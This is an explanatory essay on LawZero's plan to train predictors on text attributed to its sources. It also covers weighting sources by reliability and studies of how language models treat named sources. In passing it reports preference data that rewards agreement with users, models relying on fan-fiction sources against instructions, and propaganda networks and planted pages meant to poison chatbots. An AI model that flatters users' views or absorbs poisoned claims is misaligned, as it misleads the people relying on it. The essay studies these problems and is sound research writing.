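Value judgements return when people use the system. LawZero wants to use it first as a guardrail, a filter that estimates how likely another AI system's action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. "Harm" is a thick term. Bengio and colleagues accept that people have to decide which events count as harmful, and they expect the system to hedge when the word has several possible readings, which would make it more cautious. Hedging helps when the word is vague, but not when two people understand each other perfectly and still disagree about whether losing a badly paid job is a harm.

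### Too few established facts

Most text about history, politics and psychology would consist of attributed claims. The predictor would see factual syntax mainly in mathematics, code and scientific data, and might not learn how to use it anywhere else. Asked in factual syntax about the minimum wage and jobs, it might simply give the answer that people usually give. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk in which he still called the process "truthification", acknowledged that factual syntax would get little direct training data. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned and not just what a person would say.)

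LawZero's answer is to treat whether a claim is true as a hidden variable. To explain "A said X", the predictor must also estimate whether X is true, so it practises factual syntax on every subject people write about. Bengio and colleagues also expect that facts will usually explain the records more briefly than anything else could. If a chemical compound has a certain property, that one fact explains the matching claims in papers, patents and product labels in a dozen languages. Without it, each claim would need its own explanation.

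But this practice doesn't correct the predictor, because no record shows whether its estimate about the minimum wage was right. Training tests only whether the estimate helped to explain what people wrote, and a hidden variable that had come to mean "respected economists say that higher minimum wages cost jobs" might explain the same texts nearly as well. Bengio named this kind of drift in meaning when someone at the talk asked which part of the programme might prove hardest. He had arguments against it but couldn't rule it out completely.

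The main argument is that a variable with the wrong meaning would fail to fit some of the data, because it has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and later measurements, and respected economists are sometimes wrong. This is more convincing for medicine, where trials regularly overturn what doctors say, than for history, where decisive measurements are rare. Bengio and colleagues propose testing it by asking about the same claim in factual and attributed form, by checking whether paraphrases get the same answer, and by using factual syntax on topics that training covered mostly through attributed claims. They want the system to express uncertainty or decline to answer where a variable's meaning is poorly anchored, so it might decline rather often on politics.

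### Who decides what is established

The system's designers decide which statements count as established fact. Bengio and colleagues limit verified facts to what someone has directly measured, computed or proved, yet one of their examples is "The Earth orbits the Sun", which is a conclusion drawn from a great many measurements. Elsewhere they class scientific theories as attributed claims, so that the system isn't bound to the current consensus, but they also allow designers to give some scientific statements a factual meaning. In his talk, Bengio classed claims in scientific papers, like tweets, as things someone said.

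Measurements need judgement too. Pathologists have counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides, so marking one of those counts as established means deciding which pathologist to believe.

Putting a false claim in factual syntax is a much worse mistake than recording a true claim as something a source said. The predictor can still assign a high probability to the attributed claim, but it gives the false one a probability of 1, which no later evidence can lower. By Rudner's argument, this difference supports LawZero's rule of attributing a claim whenever there is doubt.

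The first working version may follow a looser rule. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Bengio for 80,000 Hours, suggested using existing language models to label who said what and to produce a list of verified facts, limited at first to things that 99.9% of people would accept. Bengio replied that this was "exactly the plan". It is probably a sensible way to get a prototype running, but it tests for agreement rather than proof. Value judgements that almost nobody disputes might well pass, and "The Earth is more than 10,000 years old" would probably fail in the United States. Any mistakes the labelling model makes would also enter the training set as certainties.

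Attribution offers some protection against deliberate tampering. If an attacker plants a web page containing a false claim, the training set records only that the claim appeared there. Bengio and colleagues note that this doesn't help if the attacker can tamper with the program that marks text as established fact or as something someone said.

### Recovering what people believe and want

To explain why someone said something, the system usually needs to estimate both what they believe and what they want. A union organiser who calls the minimum wage exploitative may care about the workers and think employers could easily pay more. Or she may doubt that employers could pay more but want to recruit members.

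Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. Let π be a complete description of what a person does in every situation, R her values, and p the "planner", meaning everything that leads from values to action, including her reasoning and her mistakes. Then

p(R) = π.

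An observer sees only π, and very different pairs of p and R produce it. The person being observed may be perfectly rational and value doing exactly what she does. She may have the opposite values and be perfectly irrational, always choosing the worst option by those values. Or she may have no values and simply act that way.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out these silly pairs. Any pair that produces π must contain roughly as much information as π, and each silly pair adds only a line or two to that. The silly pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be, and a realistic account of someone's values and biases may well be longer. To choose the realistic account, an observer needs an assumption about what counts as a mistake, which can't be learned from the behaviour. Asking the organiser what she wants doesn't solve this,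 because her answer is also behaviour.

The result matters for LawZero because P_0 favours short descriptions, the kind of preference that Armstrong and Mindermann found insufficient. Bengio and colleagues don't discuss the theorem, but they class beliefs, thoughts and intentions as unobservable and say that we can only infer their probability. That seems right, since a system that spreads its probability over several accounts of the organiser's motives doesn't treat any one of them as certain. But how it spreads the probability will depend partly on P_0.

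The theorem is much less of a problem for ordinary factual claims, because statutes and payslips are evidence of the wage rate whatever the organiser wants. It also doesn't prevent anyone from predicting her next speech, since all the rival pairs give the same prediction. It becomes a problem when someone asks the system what people really value, for example to satisfy those values.

### What LawZero has proved and what it assumes

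Bengio and colleagues separate established facts from things people said more clearly than most. They assume that facts about the world will be central to the best explanations of what people say, that statements in factual syntax will keep their ordinary meaning, and that with enough computing power the predictor will come close to P_n on nearly all the questions people ask it.

They use the assumption about closeness to prove that confident errors become rare. An example of such an error is the predictor giving a claim a probability above 0.95 when P_n is below 0.90. The short proof adds little to the assumption, because every error of this kind is a gap of more than 0.05 between the predictor and P_n, and the assumption already implies that gaps of that size become rare. P_n itself can also be wrong if the records are poor or P_0 is a bad starting point.

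Their main theorem concerns another risk, that training will produce a predictor whose errors combine to cause serious harm. It too follows in a few lines of algebra from the assumption that training doesn't make such predictors much more common than they were at the start. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and mentions experiments that could test them.

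The paper reports no experiments. Its design calls for a predictor trained from scratch, but Bengio and colleagues suggest that someone could first fine-tune an existing language model on contextualized data. It would take fairly little compute to train two copies of a model on many repetitions of the same false claim, attribute the claim to a source in only one copy's data, and then ask both copies whether it is true.

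### Adding only the web address

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested a much lighter form of attribution called MeCo. They put the website's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document and trained the model to predict the document but not the address. They left the addresses out for the last 10% of training so that the finished model would work without them. This stage was necessary because a model trained with addresses throughout averaged only 50.3 on ten standard tests when the addresses were missing, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model.

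The team trained models with 600 million, 1.6 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and addresses helped at every size. These are the results for 1.6 billion parameters:

| What came before each document | Tokens of training text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| Nothing | 240 billion | 56.7 |
| Web address | 160 billion | 56.7 |
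| A random string for each website | 160 billion | 56.7 |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 160 billion | 56.2 |
| A short topic written by a language model | 160 billion | 56.6 |

The model trained with web addresses matched an ordinary one trained on 50% more text. It scored 38.5 instead of 35.2 on TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, but did slightly worse on three of the other tests. Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each experiment, so the smaller differences may be noise.

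The model did just as well when each website was labelled with the same random string throughout, even though the string gave no hint of whether the site was an encyclopedia or a joke forum. Labels therefore seem to help mainly by showing which documents come from the same place. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may identify which groups of documents are worth learning from, or that the grouping may just help it organise the material, regardless of quality.

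Real web addresses do affect how a finished model answers. Gao and colleagues put an address in front of commonsense questions, without worked examples. The model answered 60.9% correctly with the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. It had evidently learned how people write on different kinds of site.

However, a model that answers as a trivia site would is still imitating a source, which LawZero wants to avoid. A single web address for a whole document also doesn't show which claims are the reporter's and which are those of the senator she quotes. Gao and colleagues didn't test whether the addresses make a model harder to mislead by repetition.

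### Telling "A believes X" from "X"

The case for rewriting models' training data is weaker if ordinary models already keep track of who believes what. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 models for this in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), using KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions. Developers have since replaced most of those models.

In one task, a user states a belief and asks the model to confirm that they hold it, as in "I believe that the federal minimum wage is $9. Do I believe that the federal minimum wage is $9?" The right answer is yes. GPT-4o answered 98.2% of such questions correctly when the belief was true but only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

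The models did much better when the false belief was someone else's rather than the user's. On questions like "Mary believes that the wage is $9. Does Mary believe that the wage is $9?", the newer models in the study averaged 95%, compared with 62.6% when the user held the false belief. So they could usually separate a belief from a fact. A likely explanation is that developers train models to correct users' mistakes, and the models did this even when asked only about the user's belief, though the scores can't confirm this explanation.

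The task is also easier in KaBLE than in pretraining, because each question states who holds the belief. A model learning from ordinary web text often has to infer that.

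## How much weight to give a factual claim

Recording who said what in a training set doesn't establish which statements are true. Suppose one newspaper reports that a bill passed, and two gossip blogs report that it failed. If the newspaper is much more reliable than the blogs, counting reports gives the wrong answer. A standard result in probability shows how to weight each source instead.

### Adding up independent sources

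Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely before anyone reports anything. If a source is right with probability p whichever answer is true, it is p/(1 − p) times as likely to say A when A is true as when B is true. Hearing it say A therefore multiplies the odds of A by p/(1 − p). If the sources are independent, meaning that one source's mistakes don't make another's more likely, these ratios multiply and their logarithms add. Each source then gets the weight

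w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose the newspaper is right 90% of the time and each blog 60%. The newspaper's weight is then ln 9, or about 2.20, and each blog's is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the newspaper reports that the bill passed and two independent blogs report that it failed, the bill still probably passed, with odds of 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1. If six independent blogs report that it failed, their combined ratio is 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, which is more than the newspaper's 9. The bill then probably failed, though the odds are only about 1.3 to 1. But if five of those blogs copied the sixth, all six count as one, and the odds that the bill passed are 9 / 1.5, or 6 to 1.

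A source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because its "yes" is evidence for "no". A source that could never be wrong would get an infinite weight, so no number of other sources could outvote it.

### Copies

Ordinary pretraining instead weights a claim by how often it appears. Given the seven reports about the bill and no indication of who wrote them, a model would learn to give "failed" a probability of 6/7. If five of the blogs were copies, the correct probability is 1/7.

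Copies are common on the web. Katherine Lee and colleagues reported in 2021 that a widely used training set contained one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times, and that removing repeated text (deduplication) made models reproduce memorised passages about ten times less often. Developers now routinely deduplicate, but software that matches strings of words will miss a press release that six websites have each rewritten. Some publishers also produce copies on purpose. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* describes the "Pravda network", a group of websites and social media accounts that aggregate pro-Russian propaganda, possibly so that chatbots will reproduce it.

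Deduplication can also destroy information. Six reporters who each watched the vote might publish nearly the same sentence, and deleting five of their reports discards real confirmation. It would be better to keep one copy of the text and an estimate of how many independent sources support it. One rough method multiplies each later source's weight by the probability that it did not copy. In the six-blog example, the blogs lose their lead once each later blog has more than about a 12% chance of having copied the first.

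### Estimating reliability without an answer key

The rule requires p, the proportion of a source's claims that are right. A developer usually doesn't know p, because measuring it directly would require already knowing the answers. But the developer can sometimes estimate it from the pattern of agreement between sources alone.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla label the same thousand claims as true or false, and each makes mistakes independently. Ana and Ben agree on 74% of the claims, Ana and Carla on 58%, and Ben and Carla on 56%. For each person let q = 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. For Ana and Ben,

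2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = q(Ana) × q(Ben),

and the same holds for the other pairs. The three products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. If everyone does better than chance, the only solution is that Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Carla 60%. Nobody had to look up a single answer. But accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce exactly the same agreement, so the method has to assume that the labellers are mostly right.

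Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a general method in 1979, using the example of anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients. It works in a loop:

1. Take the majority label for each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each labeller with that guess, and estimate how often they give each label to items of each true class.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to labellers who make fewer errors.
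4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The method estimates separate error rates for each class, so it can detect a labeller who marks nearly everything "true" and give that person's "true" labels very little weight. If the method were applied to value judgements, it would treat a minority's moral views as mistakes and reduce that minority's influence on every other question.

Truth-discovery methods apply the same loop to websites. In TruthFinder (2007), Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu started from the formula

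confidence in a claim = 1 − (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂)(1 − t₃)…,

where each t is the trustworthiness of a site that makes the claim. Three sites with a trustworthiness of 0.6 give a confidence of 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94. A site's trustworthiness is the average confidence of its claims, so the program alternates between the two calculations. Yin and colleagues tested it on the authors that online bookshops listed for the same books. In this formula even a poor site adds support, which is reasonable for lists of authors, where two careless shops are unlikely to invent the same wrong name, but risky for yes-or-no questions. They also added a correction because sites copy one another.

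In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Google researchers scored 119 million web pages on the accuracy of their facts. Programs had extracted 2.8 billion facts from web pages, but the programs also made mistakes. A wrong birthplace might be the website's error or the program's, so the researchers estimated both kinds of error together. Popular gossip sites tended to score badly, even though many other pages linked to them.

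Developers can also buy ratings. In *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score web text from 0.1 to 1, using the combined scores of three rating services, weighted 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. To get enough low-scoring examples, they damaged good text and lowered its score according to how much information survived. Text kept 40% of its score when a program replaced "is" with "is not" and "good" with "bad", and 95% when some words were repeated. These scores mix truth with readability, so a developer shouldn't use them as p.

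### When the loop settles on a shared error

Suppose instead that Ana is right 90% of the time and Ben 60%, and that Carla copies all of Ben's labels, so the two always agree. Ana agrees with each of them on 58% of the claims. A method that assumes independence will estimate that Ben and Carla are right 100% of the time and Ana only 58%. Labelling more claims will only make these wrong estimates more precise.

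The same thing can happen without deliberate copying if most sources got the same misconception from one textbook. The first guess is then wrong, so the sources that share the error look reliable and get more weight, which makes the error look better supported.

A developer has two main defences. One is to include some claims that someone has checked independently, for example against a statute or a payslip. Ben would get about 60% of these right, which would expose the mistake. The other is to look for shared errors. Suppose two sites are each right 90% of the time, and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. Independent sites would give the same wrong answer to only one question in a thousand. If one site copied half its answers from the other, they would give the same wrong answer to about 50 in a thousand. Shared correct answers are much weaker evidence of copying, since even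 independent sites would both be right on 81% of questions. Some mapmakers have long used this idea, drawing a street that doesn't exist to see whether it appears on a competitor's map.

### How language models treat named sources

Researchers have tested how models respond when a prompt names the source of a claim. Most of the models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

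Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a news site had given a figure between one third and three times the true answer, and asked again. They ran almost 670,000 trials, using 132 sites of known popularity and reliability. When two trials differed only in the site, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable site 51 or 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The size of the change correlated at 0.07 with the site's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability.

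Two weaknesses contributed to this. When the prompt told models to rate a site before answering again, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with the outside scores, so they had a moderately good idea of which sites were reliable. But the changes to their answers correlated at only 0.46 with their own ratings. Newer and larger models were better at resisting false figures, but not at distinguishing between sites. GPT-5 kept its correct answers 92% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5, yet both barely responded to reliability.

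The researchers had assigned the figures to sites at random, so a model did no worse if it ignored the site and judged only the figure. A reader might also reasonably doubt that a respected newspaper had published triple a well-known number. But the models could not have known that the assignment was random, and two of them did no better when they were told in the prompt that a web search had confirmed the attribution.

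*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) compares models' updates with the change in log-odds that Bayes' rule requires. On a question with four options, if a source is right with probability p and its mistakes fall equally on the three wrong options, its weight is ln(3p / (1 − p)), which is zero when p is 25% and negative below that. But Gemma and Qwen moved towards a predictor's answer when its stated accuracy was 25%, and even when it was 0%. They also moved further at 1% than at 5%, so they weren't just applying a weaker version of the rule.

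Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, gave models documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, in styles ranging from the Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction. Each document carried a web address or the label "Unknown", and the instructions told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources. The researchers set three tasks. In one, only an unreliable document contained the answer, and the model was supposed to say it didn't know. In another, a reliable and an unreliable document gave different answers. In the last, the model wrote a summary from one document of each kind. These are the failure rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction and the reliable one, where there was one, was in Britannica's style:

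| Model | Answered from fan fiction alone | Failed to give Britannica's answer | Used fan fiction in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

The models with step-by-step reasoning (all of these except GPT-4o) usually chose the better of two conflicting sources, but they rarely treated a single bad source as insufficient. In terms of the weights, they could compare 2.20 with 0.41 but didn't account for a total close to zero. Gemini sometimes wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction wasn't a factual source and used it anyway.

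A model can also give more weight to a source's name than to what it publishes. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested twelve fairly small models on news about 3,855 events, using three articles per event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models chose the left-leaning and centrist outlets more often. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted with the names, so models chose a right-leaning article more often when it carried a left-leaning outlet's name. Telling the models not to be biased had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. But a model can choose an article without believing it, and some of these outlets may be more accurate than others.

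### Repetition against reliability

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the problem of the copied blogs almost directly. They gave 13 models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event, and named an invented source for each. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. The researchers then put a government agency against social media in three ways:

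| Support for the social media version | Average shift, in percentage points | Version the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 | Social media |
| One user, whose table appeared twice | 30.0 | Social media |
| Two users, named above a single table | 6.2 | Government |

The log-odds rule gives a claim more weight when a second independent user makes it, but not when the same user repeats it. The models instead responded strongly to repeated text and only slightly to a second independent user. Warning them in the prompt that repetition shouldn't influence their choice helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference.

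Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues kept one copy of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, unchanged and showed it each conflict once, then trained a second copy to give the same probabilities even when one table appeared twice. Together with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and preserved at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources. It also worked for kinds of source absent from the training. The team tried it on only one model, and with neat tables instead of web pages.

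These experiments all concern text in a prompt. In pretraining, repetition changes the model itself, and no prompt about credibility accompanies the text.

### Whether training can teach a model which sources to believe

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) found that a model can learn from its training data which sources' statements to absorb. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings, then fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about those people ("What did xyz do? Queen"). The training data also included statements about who each string stood for, each beginning with one of two random tags. Statements with one tag always matched the answers ("xyz is Cleopatra"), and statements with the other never did.

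The researchers then trained the model on statements about new people, with the same tags but no questions. Afterwards, it answered questions about those people better if the statements had carried the reliable tag. The researchers had not told the model what the tags meant, and giving more weight to statements with one tag than the other did not reduce its loss in this second stage.

The effect was small, and the researchers only partly understand it. In one test the model learned even more from a tag it had never seen before. The model also relied too heavily on the tags. When they were accurate 95% of the time, it learned false statements with the usually reliable tag more than true statements with the usually unreliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model might come to trust a conspiracy theory in the same way if the theory has plenty of consistent-looking support, which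 is the same failure as the loop that trusted Ben and Carla.

This experiment used artificial data, and real pretraining text rarely has such clear tags. As Ahdritz and Kleiman point out, models mostly have to recognise sources by their style. Adding web addresses, as Gao and colleagues did, would at least give a model a label it could associate with a source's reputation.

### Election answers in 2026

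Chatbots that search the web face these problems every day. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, audited seven chatbots before the 2026 US midterm elections and published the results in Politico on 25 September. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of 168 answers cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local newspaper. The share ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

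NewsGuard wrote its prompts around twelve such sites, six on each side, so these figures don't show how often an ordinary election question would bring one up. They also don't show that the answers were false. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the left-leaning networks published far more often during the period. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside chatbots.

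A month later, NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) gave a similar example. Asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann. It belongs to a group of 37 websites that a security firm had linked together, and nobody has established who runs them. If one organisation does, they should count as a single source, however many of them a search returns. (Every statement on such a site could be accurate and the site could still mislead by what it leaves out.)

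Accuracy is easier to measure for questions with an official answer. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, found outdated or inaccurate information in 13.9% of chatbots' answers about how to vote. For example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of their testing through a programming interface, but the nonprofit said the ordinary website gave comparable results. On a question like this, the election office's page should outweigh any number of other sites.

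### Why reliability varies by topic

The US Department of Labor is almost never wrong about the current minimum wage, but any forecast it made of how a $15 minimum would affect jobs would deserve much less confidence. A union leaflet is probably right about when the union meets but less reliable about what employers can afford. A single p for each source hides these differences. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their study and note that nobody has large-scale reliability scores by source and topic.

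Models already take topic into account to some extent when they judge a source. When Khan and colleagues attributed medical papers to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, models chose them over papers attributed to other journals and conferences 96% of the time, compared with 19% for computer vision papers. Guan's models also gave a river forecaster's record less weight when he talked about spirits.

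A developer who wants a separate p for each topic will soon run out of checked claims. The usual remedy is to start from the source's overall record and let evidence on the topic gradually replace it:

p(topic) = (correct claims on the topic + k × overall p) / (checked claims on the topic + k).

Suppose a newspaper is right 90% of the time overall, but only one of its three checked claims about immigration law was correct. With k = 10, its estimated reliability on that topic is (1 + 9)/(3 + 10), or about 77%. The three claims alone would give 33%. A larger k makes the estimate change more slowly.

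A model can underestimate a source's reliability for reasons unrelated to the source's record. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that received reports from a source with a stated reliability of 0.8. In one comparison, the model declined to use the report 46% of the time when the prompt described the source as Black, and 9% of the time when it said he was white. When the model did use the report, it gave the Black source slightly more credit (0.85 against 0.81). But declining to use a report is equivalent to giving the source a reliability of 0.5, so averaged over all the trials, the Black source's effective reliability was 0.69, compared with 0.78 for the white source. A developer who looked only at the reports the model used would have missed this bias. The gap in overall reliability disappeared when the prompt described both men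 as professors.

### Experts and dissenters

If 100 experts agreed on a yes-or-no question, and each was independently right just 60% of the time, the odds in their favour would be 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 400 quadrillion to 1. Nobody should be that confident, because experts read the same journals, use the same data and train under one another. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of independent opinions as

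n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of experts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.2, this is about 4.8, which makes the odds roughly 7 to 1. Even a million more experts could not raise the effective number above 5. The formula is only a rough guide here, but it shows why a consensus among groups that used different methods is worth more than a larger consensus within one school.

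The philosopher Alvin Goldman made a similar argument in 2001. He pointed out that if a guru's followers would believe whatever the guru said, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his word. But Goldman didn't think experts had to be completely independent for their agreement to count, as long as some of them would have noticed and objected if the claim were false.

The same test applies to a dissenting minority. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, while Barry Marshall and Robin Warren suspected a bacterium. Counting opinions would have given them almost no weight. They were right, and other doctors had good reason to change their minds once trials showed that antibiotics stopped ulcers from returning. But most dissenters from a well-tested consensus turn out to be wrong, and people remember Marshall and Warren partly because cases like theirs are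 rare. A dissenter deserves more weight if they have new evidence that others can check, and less if they repeat an objection that researchers have already tested or are paid by someone with an interest in the answer.

For training data, this suggests recording how many experts hold each view, how they reached it and what evidence the dissenters offer. Giving two sides equal space would misrepresent a question on which nearly all the evidence supports one of them. Recording only the majority view would hide the kind of evidence that Marshall and Warren had. On some questions, experts have not reached a consensus. In 2015 the University of Chicago asked a panel of prominent economists whether a $15 federal minimum wage would substantially reduce employment among low-wage workers by 2020. About a quarter agreed, about a quarter disagreed, and a larger group said they were uncertain.

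## True facts chosen to support a view

In *The Budgetary Effects of the Raise the Wage Act of 2021* (2021), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate 1.4 million jobs and lift 0.9 million people out of poverty. An opponent of the increase could quote only the job losses and a supporter only the reduction in poverty, and both would be quoting the report accurately.

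Campaigners did something close to this. American Experiment, a conservative Minnesota think tank, put the 1.4 million lost jobs in the headline of *CBO* and the poverty figure further down. The Economic Policy Institute, which welcomed the bill, stressed that 27 million workers would benefit. That total includes 17 million workers who would otherwise earn less than $15 and 10 million who would otherwise earn slightly more than $15, but the Budget Office said only that "many" of the 10 million would be affected. Fortune (2021) reported the jobs and poverty figures side by side.

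Selection means choosing which true facts to report in a way that misleads. A filter that removes false statements can't remove selection, because it checks statements one at a time. Such a filter might catch an error in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CBO Restates the Obvious*, which says workers would lose $175 million in pay through reduced employment. The amount must be about $175 billion, since the same article gives a gross gain of $509 billion and Fortune gives a net gain of $333 billion. But the filter would pass "The Congressional Budget Office expects 1.4 million fewer jobs" whether or not the poverty estimate came next. A training corpus could contain that sentence ten thousand times and the poverty estimate once, and every statement in it could still be true. Estimates of source reliability don't help much either, because a source can be right about everything it reports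 and still omit relevant facts.

### What three supporting studies are worth

Suppose someone who starts with even odds on a hypothesis, such as that higher minimum wages cost jobs, reads about three studies that all support it. Each study independently has a 0.6 probability of supporting the hypothesis if the hypothesis is true and 0.4 if it is false. If the three studies were drawn at random, each multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the odds rise to 1.5³, about 3.4 to 1, or a probability of about 77%.

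Now suppose an advocate went through ten studies and picked three that support her. The reader learns only that at least three of the ten did. That happens with probability 0.988 if the hypothesis is true and 0.833 if it is false, so

new odds = 0.988 / 0.833 ≈ 1.19,

or a probability of about 54%. The three studies are weak evidence because the advocate could nearly always have found them. If she had 100 studies to choose from, she would find three almost certainly either way, and the reader should stay at 50%.

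If the reader discovers that only these three of the ten studies supported the hypothesis, the other seven outweigh them, and the probability that the hypothesis is true falls to about 16%.

An article describing the three studies could be identical in all of these cases. The weight the evidence deserves depends on how it was chosen, which authors rarely explain. Systematic reviews are an exception, because their authors report what they searched for, how many papers they found and why they excluded some. In most other text, a language model has only the three studies and must infer how they were chosen.

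### From the laboratory to the reward model

Several people have a chance to leave out a finding before it reaches a language model. In 2018, Ymkje Anna de Vries and colleagues traced some of these omissions for 105 antidepressant trials that drug companies had registered with the US regulator. The regulator judged 53 of the trials positive and 52 negative. Researchers published 52 of the positive trials but only 25 of the negative ones, and they made ten of those 25 look positive by changing which outcomes they reported. As a result, 62 of the 77 published trials (81%) appeared positive, although the regulator had judged only about half of the 105 trials positive. Later authors also cited the positive trials about three times as often as the negative ones.

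News outlets also select which facts to report. In 2011 Valentino Larcinese, Riccardo Puglisi and James Snyder compared American newspapers' economic coverage with the candidates those papers usually endorsed. When unemployment was high, papers that tended to endorse Democrats covered it more under a Republican president than under a Democratic one, relative to papers that tended to endorse Republicans. This difference could arise even if every unemployment figure the papers printed was correct.

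Developers then filter the data, which can unintentionally favour certain writers. In 2022 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues tested a quality filter modelled on the one OpenAI used for GPT-3. The filter gave higher scores to American high-school newspapers from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. It did not reliably score accurate news sources above inaccurate ones.

Finally, labellers who compare answers can check what an answer contains, but they need to know the subject already to notice an omission. They may also prefer an answer because of what it omits. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that agreement with the user's stated views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred in a widely used dataset. An answer that gives a supporter of the $15 minimum wage only the poverty figure could win such a comparison without containing anything false.

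### Does skill protect against selection?

Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people's wish to reach a conclusion affects how they look for and judge evidence. One might expect people who are good at reasoning to do less of it. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this on 1,111 Americans, in an experiment first circulated in 2013, using a table of invented results for a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
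|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Only 75% of people who used the cream improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't. But many people notice that 223 is the largest number and conclude that the cream works. Other participants saw the same four numbers in a table about whether crime had risen or fallen in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Kahan's team also swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the right answer favoured the other side.

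People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the handgun problem, they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed the most. Kahan suggested that numerate people worked out the percentages only when their first impression conflicted with their politics.

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect of skill. In a preregistered replication published in 2021, Emil Persson and colleagues found no good evidence that numeracy makes motivated reasoning worse, and in 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between the two in a large US probability sample. Researchers also dispute what these experiments measure, because someone who has read a lot of evidence that handgun bans work has a legitimate reason to double-check a table that suggests otherwise,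 even if she has no preference for either answer.

So the claim that skill makes people more biased is doubtful, but there is little evidence that skill removes the bias. In a 2013 review, Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak found that the tendency to favour one's own side had little to do with intelligence. This agrees with Mettler and Mondak's finding that partisan errors in sorting facts from opinions hardly varied with education or knowledge. One possible reason comes from David Perkins's studies of everyday argument, in which people with higher IQs came up with more arguments for their own side but not noticeably more for the other. Similarly, an advocate who reads more studies will more quickly find some that support her view.

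### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

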